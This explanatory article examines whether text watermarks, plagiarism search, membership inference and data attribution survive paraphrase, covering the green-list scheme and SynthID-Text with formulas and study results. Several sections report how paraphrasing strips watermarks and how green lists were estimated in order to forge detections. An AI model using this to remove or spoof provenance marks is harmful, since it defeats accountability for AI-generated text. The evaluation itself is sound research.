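# Do provenance and data attribution methods for text survive paraphrase?

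## What provenance methods try to show and how survival is measured

The provenance of a text covers who or what wrote it, which earlier texts it draws on, and whether a developer used it to train a large language model. Provenance methods extract evidence on these points from the text itself or from a model's behaviour. Publishers want such evidence for copyright disputes, universities for plagiarism cases, and AI companies for recognising the output of their own systems. Most of the methods depend to some degree on exact wording, which is easy to change. A paraphrase can destroy the evidence because it changes a text's wording and sentence structure while keeping its meaning.

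A reader of a newspaper article about a city council meeting may ask whether a particular chatbot wrote it. A rival paper may ask whether the article was copied from its own report. The paper that published the article may ask whether an AI company trained a model on it. Someone who asks that model about bus fares may want to know which training documents shaped the answer. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, an article that a reporter wrote without AI may later be used to train a model, and that model may still answer the question about fares entirely from other documents.

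### What a language model computes

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. After "the council voted to raise bus", for example, "fares" might get a probability of 0.6 and "lanes" 0.01. To generate text, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats.

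Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to reduce the loss. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token given probability 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 and one given 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The loss on an article is the average over its tokens. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of text, moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats this with the next batch. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. Each training document thus changes the weights slightly, and the loss on that document tends to be lower afterwards.

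### Four questions about one article

A watermark is meant to show whether a given chatbot wrote the article. As the model picks each token, the provider's software uses a secret key to bias the choice slightly, and a detector with the same key later tests for that bias. Editing weakens the signal, often faster than the share of changed tokens would suggest, because a token's contribution may depend on the tokens before it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, point out that a positive result supports a claim about one provider's mark and does not establish who submitted, edited or endorsed the text. A negative result does not show that a human wrote the text, because text from another company's model would also test negative, as would marked text after heavy editing.

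The rival paper is a case for plagiarism search, which has two tasks. Source retrieval finds the probable originals in a large collection, and alignment finds the matching passages in a given pair of texts. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams had to do source retrieval on 100,000 scientific articles. The previous year's contest covered alignment.

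This kind of search often uses BM25 or embeddings. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and an adjustment for length keeps long documents from ranking higher just because they contain more words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Embeddings can match "fares" with "ticket prices", which BM25 cannot do because the two phrases share no words.

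Membership inference tries to answer the publisher's question of whether a model trained on a particular text. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model and tosses a coin to decide whether to give the player an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The player may query the model and has to guess which it is. The simplest strategy is to guess "member" whenever the model's loss on the example is below a threshold. This can mislead, because an article full of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

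The question is broader in a copyright dispute. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) ask whether a developer used the text or a semantically equivalent variant of it. If the developer trained on a paraphrase of the council article, a test that returns "not a member" is correct about the exact words but useless to the publisher.

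*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution causally, as estimating how an output would differ if the developer had left out a training example or weighted it differently. The direct test is to retrain the model without that example and compare the outputs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this infeasible because it takes a new training run for every document. Most methods therefore approximate the effect, often with influence functions, which use gradients.

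Source tracing is a related task that identifies documents that support a response, rather than those that caused it. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) ranks candidate documents by how well each one supports the facts in a response, and distinguishes support from resemblance. An article about the same council that never mentions the fare resembles an answer about the fare but cannot be its source. A document can also support an answer without having caused it. If three newspapers ran the same agency report, all three support the answer, though the model may have learned the figure from only one of them.

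Provenance methods also differ in whether someone prepares the evidence in advance. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes keyed verification, where an owner plants a mark and later tests for it with a key, from similarity-based attribution, which compares traits the material already has. A publisher who planted no mark can only use comparison, which generally yields probabilities without a cryptographic guarantee.

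### Where the rewriting happens

Rewriting the output means that a person or another model paraphrases the model's article before publication. This can damage a watermark by replacing the tokens that carry it. It doesn't affect a membership test, which needs only the article being tested and access to the model.

Someone may paraphrase a text before a model trains on it. This threatens both membership inference and marks that a publisher has planted in its documents, because the model never trains on the exact words that the auditor tests. In plagiarism search, the paraphrase is in the suspicious copy. Attribution and source tracing may face paraphrase in both places, when a model learns from a paraphrase and then answers in different words again. A result for one place is therefore weak evidence about the other.

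Either sort of rewriting can be innocent. Liu and colleagues list paraphrasing both among the ordinary changes that material undergoes after release and among deliberate attacks. Developers now rephrase web pages in bulk because the supply of crawlable text is limited. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text, which DatologyAI generated for one family of models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents FinePhrase, a rephrased dataset of 486 billion tokens. The council article could easily have reached a model only in rephrased form. Ertan and colleagues consider a less innocent case, in which a developer paraphrases to limit legal exposure.

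### What counts as a paraphrase

Researchers have no agreed definition of paraphrase. In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) found 25 tasks in the literature that are called paraphrasing, and sorted them by whether the meaning must stay exactly the same or may shift a little. Even the strict group includes text simplification, which can lose detail. In one example, a man who settled in London and devoted himself chiefly to practical teaching becomes a man who lived there and "was a teacher". In the group that allows shifts, a dollar price for a pound of rice may become a euro price for half a kilo. Two studies that both report survival "under paraphrase" may therefore have tested very different amounts of change.

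The table shows one invented sentence from the council article rewritten to different degrees, followed by two alterations that are not paraphrases. Word overlap here is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

| Version | Text | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The city council voted on Tuesday to raise bus fares by 2 percent but did not approve the new night route. | 1.00 |
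| Synonym swaps | The town council decided on Tuesday to increase bus fares by 2 percent but did not authorise the new night route. | 0.67 |
| Full rewording | Riders will pay 2 percent more for the bus after a council vote on Tuesday, while the proposed overnight service failed to win approval. | 0.23 |
| Translation and back | On Tuesday the municipal council decided on a 2 percent increase in the price of bus tickets, but did not give its agreement to the new night line. | 0.41 |
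| Summary | Council raises bus fares, rejects night route. | 0.23 |
| "Not" dropped | The city council voted on Tuesday to raise bus fares by 2 percent but did approve the new night route. | 0.95 |
| Number changed | The city council voted on Tuesday to raise bus fares by 20 percent but did not approve the new night route. | 0.90 |

Another common measure of wording is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Delbianco and colleagues count it in tokens and divide by the length of the longer text. If each word counts as a token, the synonym version has a distance of 4/21, or 0.19, from the original, and the version without "not" has a distance of 1/21, or 0.05. By either measure, the two false sentences are the closest to the original.

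So studies add a score for meaning, usually the cosine between embeddings. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) kept a rewrite only if its cosine with the original was at least 0.75, its edit distance relative to text length was at least 0.15, and it was between half and twice as long as the original. Such scores are hard to interpret without a point of comparison, which *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) provides for BERTScore, another embedding-based similarity score. On its scale, unrelated texts get 0 and identical texts get 1. Paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13, so a shared topic accounts for only a small part of the 0.63. The 0.63 can't be compared with the 0.75 cosine threshold because the two scores use different scales.

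A rewrite that changes many words and drops a "not" can still pass this kind of filter. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited software that compares an instruction with its rewrite and flags the pair if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The software caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

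Part of the reason is that embeddings represent words by the contexts in which they occur, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains, and a sentence and its negation share nearly all of their context. The rest is that writers change only a word or two to reverse a statement but replace most of the words to restate it faithfully. In Frias's test material, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful full rewrites. When Frias held overlap equal, the two strongest of nine embedding set-ups scored a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time, so embeddings do sometimes capture the difference in meaning. However, the tests had only ten pairs per condition.

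Changed numbers are a similar problem. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each paired with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% or 5%. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This test is harder than detecting a changed figure, since the embedding must also reflect which figure is larger. Still, the result gives little reason to trust cosine similarity to distinguish a 2 percent fare rise from a 20 percent one.

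Provenance experiments have the same weakness. If the filter accepts texts with altered content, researchers may blame a method for failing on texts that were never paraphrases. Delbianco and colleagues recommend reporting both the wording distance and the meaning distance, and separately checking the facts that matter for the task.

### Error rates and ranking scores

Suppose the publisher runs a membership test on 200 articles, 100 from the training data and 100 from outside it. The test gives each article a score and flags those above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the training articles that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other articles that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random article from the training data scores higher than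 a random article from outside it, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Now suppose two of the outside articles, a weather forecast and a stock-exchange notice, are so formulaic that they get the two highest scores of all. Against the remaining 98 outside articles, a training article scores higher three times out of four. The AUC is 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735, which looks reasonably good. But the TPR at 1% FPR, the share of training articles caught when the threshold allows one false alarm per hundred outside articles, is zero, because the threshold has to sit between the two formulaic articles and every training article scores below it.

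Real tests come close to this. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on posts from the discussion site Hacker News, then applied a test that compares the model's loss on a text with how far a file compressor can shrink that text. Without any paraphrasing, the AUC was 0.724 and the TPR at 1% FPR was 3.6%.

Carlini and colleagues argued for reporting the true positive rate at low false positive rates. Their simple loss test, run on an image classifier, was right 60 percent of the time overall. An accusation depends on the test's most confident positives, which are the images with the lowest loss. Among the 1 percent with the lowest loss, the test was right about membership only 48 percent of the time.

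A false positive rate of 1 percent can still be too high. *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) objects that this way of reporting does not account for how rare true members usually are. Say the publisher checks 10,000 articles and the model trained on 100 of them. At the Hacker News rates, the test would flag three or four of those 100, along with 99 articles that the model never trained on.

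Paraphrase can also change the scores of texts that a detector should not flag, so a threshold chosen on unedited text may produce a different false positive rate after paraphrasing. *WoE Wrote It?* checks for this by paraphrasing unmarked texts in the same way as watermarked ones and counting how many its detector flags. A drop in the true positive rate is easier to interpret when a study reports such a control.

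Search methods return a ranked list and are usually evaluated by Recall@k, which is based on the true sources found in the first k results but is defined differently across papers. For the plagiarism contest, Greiner-Petter and colleagues measure the share of all true sources that appear in the first k results, averaged over the suspicious texts. In *DataDignity*, Li and colleagues count a hit if any valid source appears. If an article is assembled from four reports and a search puts one of them in the top ten, Recall@10 is 0.25 by the first definition and 1 by the second.

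## A word-list watermark after paraphrasing

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list watermark, which makes a model favour tokens from a secret list that changes at every step. *DMark* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most widely adopted watermark for models that write from left to right. Its detector mostly counts the tokens that come from these lists, so calculating how much evidence an edit removes takes only simple arithmetic.

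### How the scheme marks and detects text

The provider's software carries out four steps for each new token:

1. It combines the last h tokens with a secret key to compute a number called the seed. In the basic version h is 1, so the seed depends only on the previous token and the key.
2. It uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fixed fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The same seed always produces the same split.
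3. It adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token. This multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ before the software rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.
4. It draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

With δ = 2, each green token's weight is multiplied by 7.4. Suppose "fares" and "prices" each have a probability of 0.5 after "the council voted to raise bus", and only "fares" is green. Its probability rises to 0.88. But if "fares" were red and had a probability of 0.99, that would fall only to 0.93, even if every other token were green. The mark therefore builds up where several words are likely and hardly affects wording that is nearly fixed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the marked texts their detector missed were typically passages that the model had memorised or that followed a template, such as lists of dates and times.

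The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It recomputes the green list at each position and checks whether the token there is on it. In unmarked text each token has a chance γ of being green, so a text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. If it contains G, the z-score measures the surplus in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

In one example from the paper, γ is 0.25 and a marked passage has 36 tokens. An unmarked passage of that length would have about 9 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The marked one has 28, which is 19 more, so z is 19/2.6, or 7.3. The probability of getting that many by chance is below one in a trillion.

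Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which in theory flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. A 200-token text with γ = 0.5 needs about 128 green tokens to reach that threshold. Their marked texts averaged 159.5, a z-score of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of them.

The theoretical false positive rate somewhat understates the real one. If a writer repeats a phrase that happens to be green, the detector counts that coincidence each time, unless it scores each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false positives than expected. Many studies therefore set the threshold using the scores of texts known to be unmarked.

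A true positive can also mislead. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* that a paraphrase written by the watermarked model carries the watermark. If a reporter writes the council article and asks the chatbot to polish it, the result may test positive even though the reporting and argument are the reporter's own.

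### Why an edit costs more than one token

If an editor changes a token, the detector checks the new token at that position. It also computes the wrong green list for each of the next h positions, because their seeds depended on the old token. At all these positions, the chance of a green token falls back to γ.

Delbianco and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose an editor who doesn't know the key replaces each token independently with probability d and keeps the text the same length. A position keeps its signal only if its own token and the h tokens before it are all unchanged, which has probability (1 − d)^(h+1). The average surplus of green tokens shrinks to this fraction of its original size.

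Paraphrasing shrinks the surplus of listed words but not the random variation in the count. The surplus grows in proportion to the length of the text and the variation grows with the square root of the length, so the z-score also grows with the square root. If half the surplus survives, the detector needs four times as much text to reach the same z-score. In general, the length needed is proportional to the inverse square of the surviving fraction.

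The table applies this to the average 200-token text from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which had a z-score of 8.4 before editing. They used h = 1, so the rows for h = 4 show what would happen to a mark that starts equally strong but has a wider window.

| Tokens replaced | h | Signal that survives | z-score at 200 tokens | Length needed to restore the original z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 81% | 6.8 | 1.5 times |
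| 10% | 4 | 59% | 5.0 | 2.9 times |
| 30% | 1 | 49% | 4.1 | 4.2 times |
| 30% | 4 | 17% | 1.4 | 35 times |

With 30 percent of the tokens replaced and h = 1, the average text scores just above the threshold of z = 4, so a large share of texts would fall below it. With h = 4, the average text scores far below the threshold. It would have to be about 1,600 tokens long to reach z = 4, and about 7,000 to get back to 8.4.

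By these figures, a short window makes the watermark more resistant to editing, but it also makes it easier to forge because the lists are easier to discover. With h = 1, anyone who collects enough of the model's output can see which words follow a given word unusually often. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, estimated the green lists for 181 common words in this way and used them to help people write sentences that the detector classified as the model's output.

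Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a window of two or three tokens for the basic scheme. They also describe a variant that uses a wider window but seeds each decision with only the candidate token and one preceding token, which the key selects from the window. An edit then spoils about one other position on average, as it does with h = 1.

### A simulation of word replacement

Delbianco and colleagues checked the formula by simulating a simplified form of Google's SynthID-Text instead of a green-list watermark. Their software drew two candidate tokens, looked up a secret value of 0 or 1 for each, and kept the one with the higher value. The formula applies in the same way because each value depends on the token and the four before it. In the more favourable of two kinds of simulated text, about 59.5 percent of the marked tokens had the value 1, compared with 50 percent in unmarked text.

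They then replaced tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. The surviving signal was within one percentage point of the formula's prediction. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector still caught 95% of marked texts with up to about 8% of tokens replaced in 1,000-token texts, 14% in 2,000-token texts and 20% in 4,000-token texts. In simulated text with less freedom in word choice, where the bias was about half as large, the detector needed texts roughly four times as long to tolerate the same amount of editing.

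The detector can't tell which positions paraphrasing has damaged, so they stay in the count and add noise. A 4,000-token text with half its positions intact therefore gives weaker evidence of a watermark than an unedited text of 2,000 tokens. A provider could easily overlook this, count only the surviving tokens, and expect about twice the true tolerance. For 4,000 tokens, that calculation gives a tolerance of 36 percent, but the true limit is 20 percent.

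The detector did much worse on short texts. With 10 percent of tokens replaced, it confirmed the mark in 24 percent of marked 200-token texts, compared with 90 percent of marked 3,200-token texts. Delbianco and colleagues designed it to report "inconclusive" when the evidence fits both marked and unmarked text, and it did so for about two-thirds of the marked 200-token texts.

The detector could recognise uncertain cases only if the researchers had calibrated it for edited text. When they calibrated it on unedited text and then gave it marked texts with 15 percent of the tokens replaced, it wrongly reported the mark as unsupported in 80 to 99.8 percent of cases, compared with an intended rate of 10 percent. A provider that tests its detector only on unedited output may therefore be badly wrong about edited text.

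The simulation models word replacement, not paraphrase. Its replacement words make no sense in context, the length never changes, and the edits are spread evenly across the text. People and models that paraphrase also insert, delete and reorder words, and often shorten the text.

Paraphrasers also tend to rewrite some passages completely and leave others alone, which can preserve more of the signal than the formula predicts. If an editor rewrites three of ten equally long paragraphs, up to 30 percent of the tokens change but nearly 70 percent of the signal survives, even with h = 4. The formula gives 17 percent when 30 percent of the tokens change at random. Researchers therefore can't predict a paraphrase's effect on a watermark from the share of changed words alone and have to test actual paraphrasers.

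### Paraphrasing software in 2023

In their original paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that removing the mark from a long text would generally require changing at least a quarter of the tokens. They assumed a strict version of the scheme that never uses red tokens, and an editor who knows the lists and picks the most damaging changes. A model that rewrites every sentence doesn't need the lists, because it can easily change more than a quarter of the tokens.

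Krishna and colleagues built an 11-billion-parameter model called DIPPER for this purpose. They trained it on different English translations of the same foreign novels, matched paragraph by paragraph, so that it learned to reword whole paragraphs and move content between sentences. They then watermarked 300-token texts from the language models GPT2-XL and OPT-13B and measured detection at a 1% false positive rate. They cut the original, the paraphrase and the human comparison text to the same number of words, so shorter paraphrases alone do not explain the results.

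Before paraphrasing, the detector caught 100 percent of the GPT2-XL texts and 99.9 percent of the OPT-13B texts. After the mildest paraphrase, it caught 97.1 and 96.2 percent. After the strongest, which also reordered content, it caught 57.2 and 52.8 percent.

About 94 percent of the strongest paraphrases scored above the average for pairs of human translations on an embedding-based measure of similarity in meaning. Such measures can miss a dropped "not", so this figure may overstate how many paraphrases kept the original meaning.

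The watermark held up better than DetectGPT, which needs no watermark and looks for text to which a language model assigns an unusually high probability compared with slight variations of it. Its detection rate on the GPT2-XL texts fell from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. Krishna and colleagues concluded that providers should instead store their output and search it for matches.

Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased marked 300-token continuations of news articles, again from OPT-13B, up to five times, with each round rewriting the previous round's output. At a 1% false positive rate, one round with DIPPER reduced detection from 99.8 to 80.7 percent, and one round with a small Llama 2 chat model reduced it to 54.6 percent. After five rounds it was below 20 percent. They also report that detection fell from 99.3 to 9.7 percent under repeated paraphrasing, and to 4 percent for texts from a smaller model,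 OPT-1.3B, when they kept whichever paraphrase the detector scored lowest. For marked texts of only 50 or 100 tokens, the detector did about as well as guessing after repeated paraphrasing.

The repeated paraphrases lost some content. Human raters gave 70 percent of the DIPPER versions at least 4 out of 5 for preserving it. In a separate test, a model answered 95.5 percent of questions correctly from passages paraphrased five times, compared with 97 percent from the originals. So the main facts usually survived paraphrasing that removed most of the watermark evidence.

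### The case for longer texts

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, replied that paraphrasing weakens the mark but rarely eliminates it. Paraphrasers reuse names, long words and whole phrases from the original, and these fragments still contain more green tokens than expected by chance. In a long enough text, even a slight surplus is statistically significant. The researchers therefore proposed measuring a watermark by how much text the detector needs, rather than by the detector's accuracy at one text length.

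GPT-3.5 and DIPPER paraphrased watermarked texts from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, with h = 1 and γ = 0.25. The detection AUC was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. Afterward it stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that were originally 600 tokens long. The AUC was higher for the longer texts even though GPT-3.5 had shortened them to about 300 tokens on average and DIPPER to about 500.

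Fourteen graduate students also rewrote marked answers, trying to remove the mark while preserving length and meaning. The best performers could win a gift certificate. The students weakened the mark more than either program did, but the detector still recognised their texts after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

The same paper gives a formula for the text length required for detection. If a paraphrase leaves each token a fraction ε more likely to be green than in unmarked text, the detector reaches a z-score of z after z²(1 − γ)/(ε²γ) tokens. By this formula, detection at 800 tokens implies that about 31.5 percent of the tokens in the students' texts were green, compared with 25 percent in unmarked text. If a more thorough rewrite left only 27.5 percent green, the detector would need about 5,500 tokens at the same false positive rate.

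The argument about length is correct, but it helps only when enough text exists. The council article might have 600 tokens, and nobody can lengthen it for the test. Each further paraphrase also sharply raises the length needed. If a paraphrase halves the remaining surplus, the test needs four times as much text.

The fragments that paraphrasers keep may also carry little of the watermark. Names, titles and set phrases are hard to reword, but the model often had little choice of token when generating them.

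The AUC figures are also less reassuring than they look, because an AUC of 0.9 can occur with a low true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used longer texts and a more forgiving measure than Sadasivan and colleagues, and did not paraphrase repeatedly, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

### Results since 2025

Wu and colleagues tested the green list on diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in any order. The standard scheme needs the previous token to choose the green list, but that token may still be blank. In one experiment, only 67 percent of tokens had a previous token in place when the model chose them, and the software left the others unmarked. In texts of about 200 tokens, the standard scheme's true positive rate before any paraphrasing was 49.6 to 71.2 percent at a 1 percent false positive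 rate, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The true positive rate was 29.6 percent after DIPPER paraphrased the texts and 17 percent after GPT-5-nano did.

The paper's own method, DMark, fills the gaps in two ways. If the previous token is missing, DMark uses the model's current top prediction for it. If the next token is already in place, DMark also favours tokens that would make that next token green. The best version of DMark detected 92 to 99.5 percent of unedited texts, 72.6 percent after paraphrasing by DIPPER and 51.2 percent after paraphrasing by GPT-5-nano.

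Wu and colleagues also replaced individual tokens in the same experiment. With 20 percent replaced, the best version still detected 83.6 percent of the texts. Both paraphrasers lowered detection more, even though DIPPER was on a mild setting. A provider that tests its watermark only against word replacement could therefore overestimate how well it withstands paraphrase.

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. Users can run these models on their own machines without the watermarking software, so the developer has to train the model to prefer green tokens. Models learn this preference imperfectly, so the watermark is weaker even before paraphrasing. With a standard green list trained into the weights of Llama 3 8B, the detector identified 83 percent of watermarked 200-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. One paraphrase by Qwen3.5-9B,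 an open model, reduced this to 25 percent, and three rounds reduced it to 12 percent.

The paper's own method, OpenMark, replaces the random lists with a small network that learns, together with the language model, which tokens to favour in a given context. Its score fell from 92 percent before paraphrasing to 32 percent after one paraphrase and 17 percent after three.

| Study | Marked model | Tokens | Paraphraser | TPR at 1% FPR before | TPR at 1% FPR after |
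|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | GPT2-XL | 300 | DIPPER, strongest setting | 100% | 57.2% |
| Krishna and colleagues | OPT-13B | 300 | DIPPER, strongest setting | 99.9% | 52.8% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | OPT-13B | 300 | DIPPER, once | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | OPT-13B | 300 | Llama 2 7B chat, once | 99.8% | 54.6% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | OPT-13B | 300 | Repeated paraphrasing, five rounds | 99.8% | below 20% |
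| Wu and colleagues, standard scheme | Diffusion models, 7–8 billion parameters | about 200 | DIPPER, mild setting | 49.6–71.2% | 29.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, standard scheme | Diffusion models, 7–8 billion parameters | about 200 | GPT-5-nano | 49.6–71.2% | 17.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, best DMark version | Diffusion models, 7–8 billion parameters | about 200 | GPT-5-nano | 92.0–99.5% | 51.2% |
| Xue and colleagues, standard scheme in the weights | Llama 3 8B | 200 | Qwen3.5-9B, once | 83% | 25% |
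| Xue and colleagues, standard scheme in the weights | Llama 3 8B | 200 | Qwen3.5-9B, three times | 83% | 12% |
| Xue and colleagues, OpenMark | Llama 3 8B | 200 | Qwen3.5-9B, once | 92% | 32% |

The newer figures for the standard scheme are much lower. Better paraphrasers may be one reason, but the watermarks were also weaker before paraphrasing. At 1% FPR, the detection threshold is a z-score of about 2.3. A text that starts at 8.4 can lose 70 percent of its signal and still be detected, while one that starts at 3 is missed after losing a quarter. If a detector misses many texts before any editing, many others are probably just above the threshold, and even a light paraphrase will push them below it. This would explain why DIPPER at a mild setting barely affected detection in Krishna and colleagues' tests, while the detection rate in Wu and colleagues' tests was only 29.6 percent.

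The shorter texts in the newer studies have the same effect. Results differ even when the model, text length and paraphraser are the same. After paraphrasing with DIPPER, 52.8 percent of the OPT-13B texts were still detectable in one 2023 study and 80.7 percent in the other. The two studies used different prompts and ran DIPPER differently.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in mind a provider that runs the watermarking software on a model that writes from left to right. Neither of the newer studies tests this case, so their figures of 12 to 30 percent do not estimate what a chatbot company would see.

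*WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) does work with that kind of model. It generates text in chunks, writing several versions of each with different seeds and keeping the one that best combines many green tokens with closeness to the model's unmarked output. The detector then combines the evidence from all the chunks. Against two attacks based on Parrot, a sentence-by-sentence paraphraser from 2021, this improved detection by 10.3 and 9.4 percentage points over the standard scheme. However, Parrot is a much weaker test than the models people now use to rewrite text.

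## SynthID-Text and the European rule on marking AI text

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built for the Gemini chatbot, is the best-known text watermark in commercial use. The company announced it in May 2024 in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, and Dathathri, See and colleagues then published the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). Anthropic now uses a version of it for its Claude models, largely because European law has required providers to mark AI-generated text since August 2026.

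### How the tournament works

Like the green-list scheme, SynthID-Text computes a seed from a secret key and the preceding tokens, of which the published experiments used four. The seed assigns every token in the vocabulary a random value of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. With three rounds, the software picks each new token as follows:

1. It draws eight candidates from the model's next-token distribution. A likely token may appear several times.
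2. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher first-round value in each pair. If the values are equal, it picks one of the two at random.
3. It pairs the four winners and compares their second-round values, then does the same for the last two with their third-round values.
4. The remaining candidate becomes the next token.

The published experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would require drawing about a billion candidates per token. The software can avoid this by calculating how each round changes the probabilities.

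The detector recomputes each token's value in every round and averages these values. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. Marked text scores higher because tokens with the value 1 tend to win.

How much higher depends on C, the probability that two draws from the next-token distribution give the same token. When the two first-round candidates are the same token, the winner has the value 1 half the time. When they differ, the winner has the value 1 unless both candidates have 0, so it has a 1 three times out of four. The overall probability of a 1 is C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4, which equals 1/2 + (1 − C)/4. The first-round signal is the surplus over one half:

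signal = (1 − C)/4

Suppose "fares" and "prices" are equally likely to follow "the council voted to raise bus". Two draws agree half the time, so C is 0.5 and the signal is 0.125. If "fares" has a probability of 0.95 and "prices" has 0.05, C is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and the signal is only about 0.024.

The number of tokens needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal, so a text made up entirely of such near-certain words would need about 28 times as many tokens as one made up of even choices. Counting only the first round, the average marked text would reach the threshold for a 1% false positive rate after about 90 tokens with even choices and about 2,400 with near-certain words.

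Later rounds add evidence, but each adds less than the one before. If "fares" and "prices" start out equally likely, and "fares" has a 1 and "prices" a 0 in the first round, "fares" makes up three-quarters of the winners on average, which leaves less choice for the second round. For two equally likely words, the average signal falls from 0.125 in the first round to 0.109 in the second.

Factual text therefore carries a weak mark, as it does under the green-list scheme. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only correct next word. In the council article, the mark would be mostly in the connecting prose, with little in the names, the date or the size of the fare rise.

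This problem may get worse as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can also make their output less varied.

### The live test and tests after paraphrase

In its standard form, SynthID-Text does not favour any word on average. If the model gives "fares" and "prices" a 50 percent chance each, "fares" wins 75 percent of first-round matches when it has a 1 and "prices" has a 0, 25 percent when the values are reversed, and 50 percent when they are equal. Over many seeds, this averages to the original 50 percent, so a provider can hope to mark text without making it worse.

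Google used live Gemini traffic to test whether watermarking affects response quality. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both slightly favoured the watermarked model. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference. Neither study measured how well the watermark survives editing.

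Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing by a language model weakens the mark, and add that such paraphrasing usually changes the text significantly. Outside researchers have mostly tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text. As *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) explains, Gemini reports only whether it found a mark, not a score, so researchers cannot measure how much of the signal an edit removes.

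The broadest comparison is WaterPark, a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that tested ten watermarks against 12 kinds of alteration. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* cites its true positive rates for SynthID-Text, which were 99.8 percent on unedited text and 49.8 percent after moderate paraphrasing. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT reduced detection below 30 percent for every watermark in the study.

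*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* also describes a new test, in which a small Qwen model paraphrased marked text from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Before any editing, the detector recognised only 6 of 30 marked texts and classed the other 24 as uncertain. Of 59 paraphrases of those six texts, 58 no longer tested positive. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts. These results suggest that the detector was badly configured at least as much as they suggest that the watermark is fragile.

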